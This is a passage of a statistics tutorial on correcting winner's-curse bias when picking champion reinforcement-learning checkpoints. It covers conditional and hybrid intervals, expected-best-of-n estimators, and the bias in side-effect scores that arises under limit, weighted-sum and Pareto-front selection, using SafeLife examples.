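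In the neighbourhood data, the average width was 1.1 percentile points for the usual interval, 3.6 for the hybrid and 21.5 for the conditional one. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) explains that the hybrid has a weaker guarantee than the conditional interval, because its coverage holds only on average over all the candidates that might have won. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) adds that the hybrid uses part of its permitted error for the simultaneous step, so it never quite matches the usual interval, even when one candidate is far ahead.

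A correction can also show that luck does not explain a disappointing retest. Andrews and colleagues reanalysed a US job-training experiment with 13 sites, one of which raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years. In a later attempt to copy that site's programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was a loss of $1,135. The conditional and hybrid corrections changed the original site's estimate by at most $3, because it had a large lead over the other sites. Luck in choosing the site therefore could not explain the failure, although Andrews and colleagues had to reconstruct the standard errors.

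These intervals assume approximately normal scores and known noise. An average over 100 levels nearly meets both conditions, but the calculation must then account for the correlation between checkpoints that played the same levels. An average over three training runs meets neither condition.

Newer methods change how the champion is chosen. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) compares four conditional intervals, including the new "p-carving", for winners chosen from independent results with known noise. P-carving adds randomness to the choice, then computes the interval from the chosen candidate's full result. The researcher has to plan this before choosing, so it can't be used for a champion that is already published.

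### The expected best of several runs

Some readers want to know what score to expect if they train several times and keep the best policy. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting the expected best score for every number of trials up to the number run. They showed that which method scores better can depend on the number of trials. In sentiment classification, logistic regression did better than a neural network with fewer than ten randomly chosen hyperparameter settings, but the network did better with more.

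Sort the scores of *B* trials from lowest to highest, *v*<sub>(1)</sub> to *v*<sub>(*B*)</sub>. The estimate for the best of *n* trials is

*V*<sub>*n*</sub> = Σ *v*<sub>(*i*)</sub> [(*i*/*B*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*i* − 1)/*B*)<sup>*n*</sup>].

This is the average maximum of *n* scores drawn with replacement. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average, because the same score can be drawn more than once. The paper proposed averaging the maximum over all groups of *n* different trials, which removes the bias. The two estimates for the five fresh reward ratios in the worked example are as follows.

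| Number of runs | Original estimate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.682 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.699 | 0.712 |
| 4 | 0.709 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.715 | 0.730 |

In reply, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that their original estimate is biased but still recommended it. In their simulation with 30 trials, it was closer to the truth on average than an unbiased estimate because it varied less. It also picked the wrong model less often when they compared two text classifiers with 15 to 30 trials each.

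At *n* = *B*, the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score, so the 0.730 in the last row comes from a single run. Ordinary bootstrap intervals don't reliably capture the uncertainty. Tang and colleagues found that with 50 trials, the coverage of 95% intervals for the expected best of 20 had fallen to about 70%. With five runs, estimates of the expected best of two or three are more useful than those of the expected best of four or five.

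Both formulas require independent trials from the same distribution, such as new seeds or randomly drawn settings. Successive checkpoints don't qualify, and neither do trials from searches that learn from earlier results. *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) specifies that the formula needs each trial's own score rather than the best score so far, so a running champion's curve can't be used. The table uses fresh scores because scores from selection levels would bias the estimate.

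### Choosing by reward and side effects

A researcher who cares about side effects will usually want them to influence the choice of champion. The researcher can set a limit on side effects, include them in a weighted sum, or choose from a Pareto front. All three methods can make the recorded side-effect score look too good.

When there is a limit on side effects, the champion is the checkpoint with the highest reward among those whose recorded side effects are within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.20, but all 20 checkpoints have a true side-effect score of 0.22, measured with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.03. About five will pass by luck, and the champion's expected recorded score is 0.18, even though its true score is over the limit. If the limit is tightened to 0.17 on the selection levels, there is still a 62% chance that at least one checkpoint will pass. If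 the champion exceeds the limit on fresh levels, the researcher should report that result instead of moving on to the runner-up. The bias is small when most checkpoints are far below the limit.

With a weighted sum *w*<sub>*R*</sub>*R* − *w*<sub>*E*</sub>*E*, luck in either score can decide the winner. For *k* equally good candidates with independent noise *s*<sub>*R*</sub> and *s*<sub>*E*</sub>, the side-effect score is too low by

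*a*<sub>*k*</sub> *w*<sub>*E*</sub>*s*<sub>*E*</sub>² / √(*w*<sub>*R*</sub>²*s*<sub>*R*</sub>² + *w*<sub>*E*</sub>²*s*<sub>*E*</sub>²).

The SafeLife leaderboard's weights of 75 and 200 gave a bias of 0.054 in the earlier example with 20 checkpoints. Reducing the weight on side effects from 200 to 75 would lower that bias only to 0.047 and would raise the bias in the reward ratio from 0.009 to 0.021.

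A front of trade-offs consists of every candidate that no other candidate beats on both scores. It requires no choice of weights and is close to what Miret and colleagues asked other researchers to map. But noise alone can create a front. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and the noise in the two scores is independent, an average of 3.6 of them will be on the front. Along the front, higher reward always comes with more side effects, so a reader would see a trade-off between policies that don't differ. If every checkpoint has a true reward ratio of 0.66 with noise of 0.02, and a true side-effect score of 0.20 with noise of 0.03, the expected ends of the front are a reward ratio of 0.70 and a side-effect score of 0.14.

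The researcher should therefore play every policy on the front on fresh levels and publish all the results, including those of policies that turn out worse on both scores. For four policies, each playing 100 levels ten times, this takes 4,000 episodes.

If new tests are impossible, the selection bootstrap is the easiest correction to adapt, because step 2 can use any of these rules and step 3 can record both scores. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019), an earlier version of their paper, also gives intervals for one score when another score decided the winner. These intervals could correct the side-effect score of a champion chosen by reward or by a weighted sum, but they require the covariance between the noise in the two scores. A researcher can estimate this covariance from the results on each of the 100 levels, if they still exist, but not from published averages.
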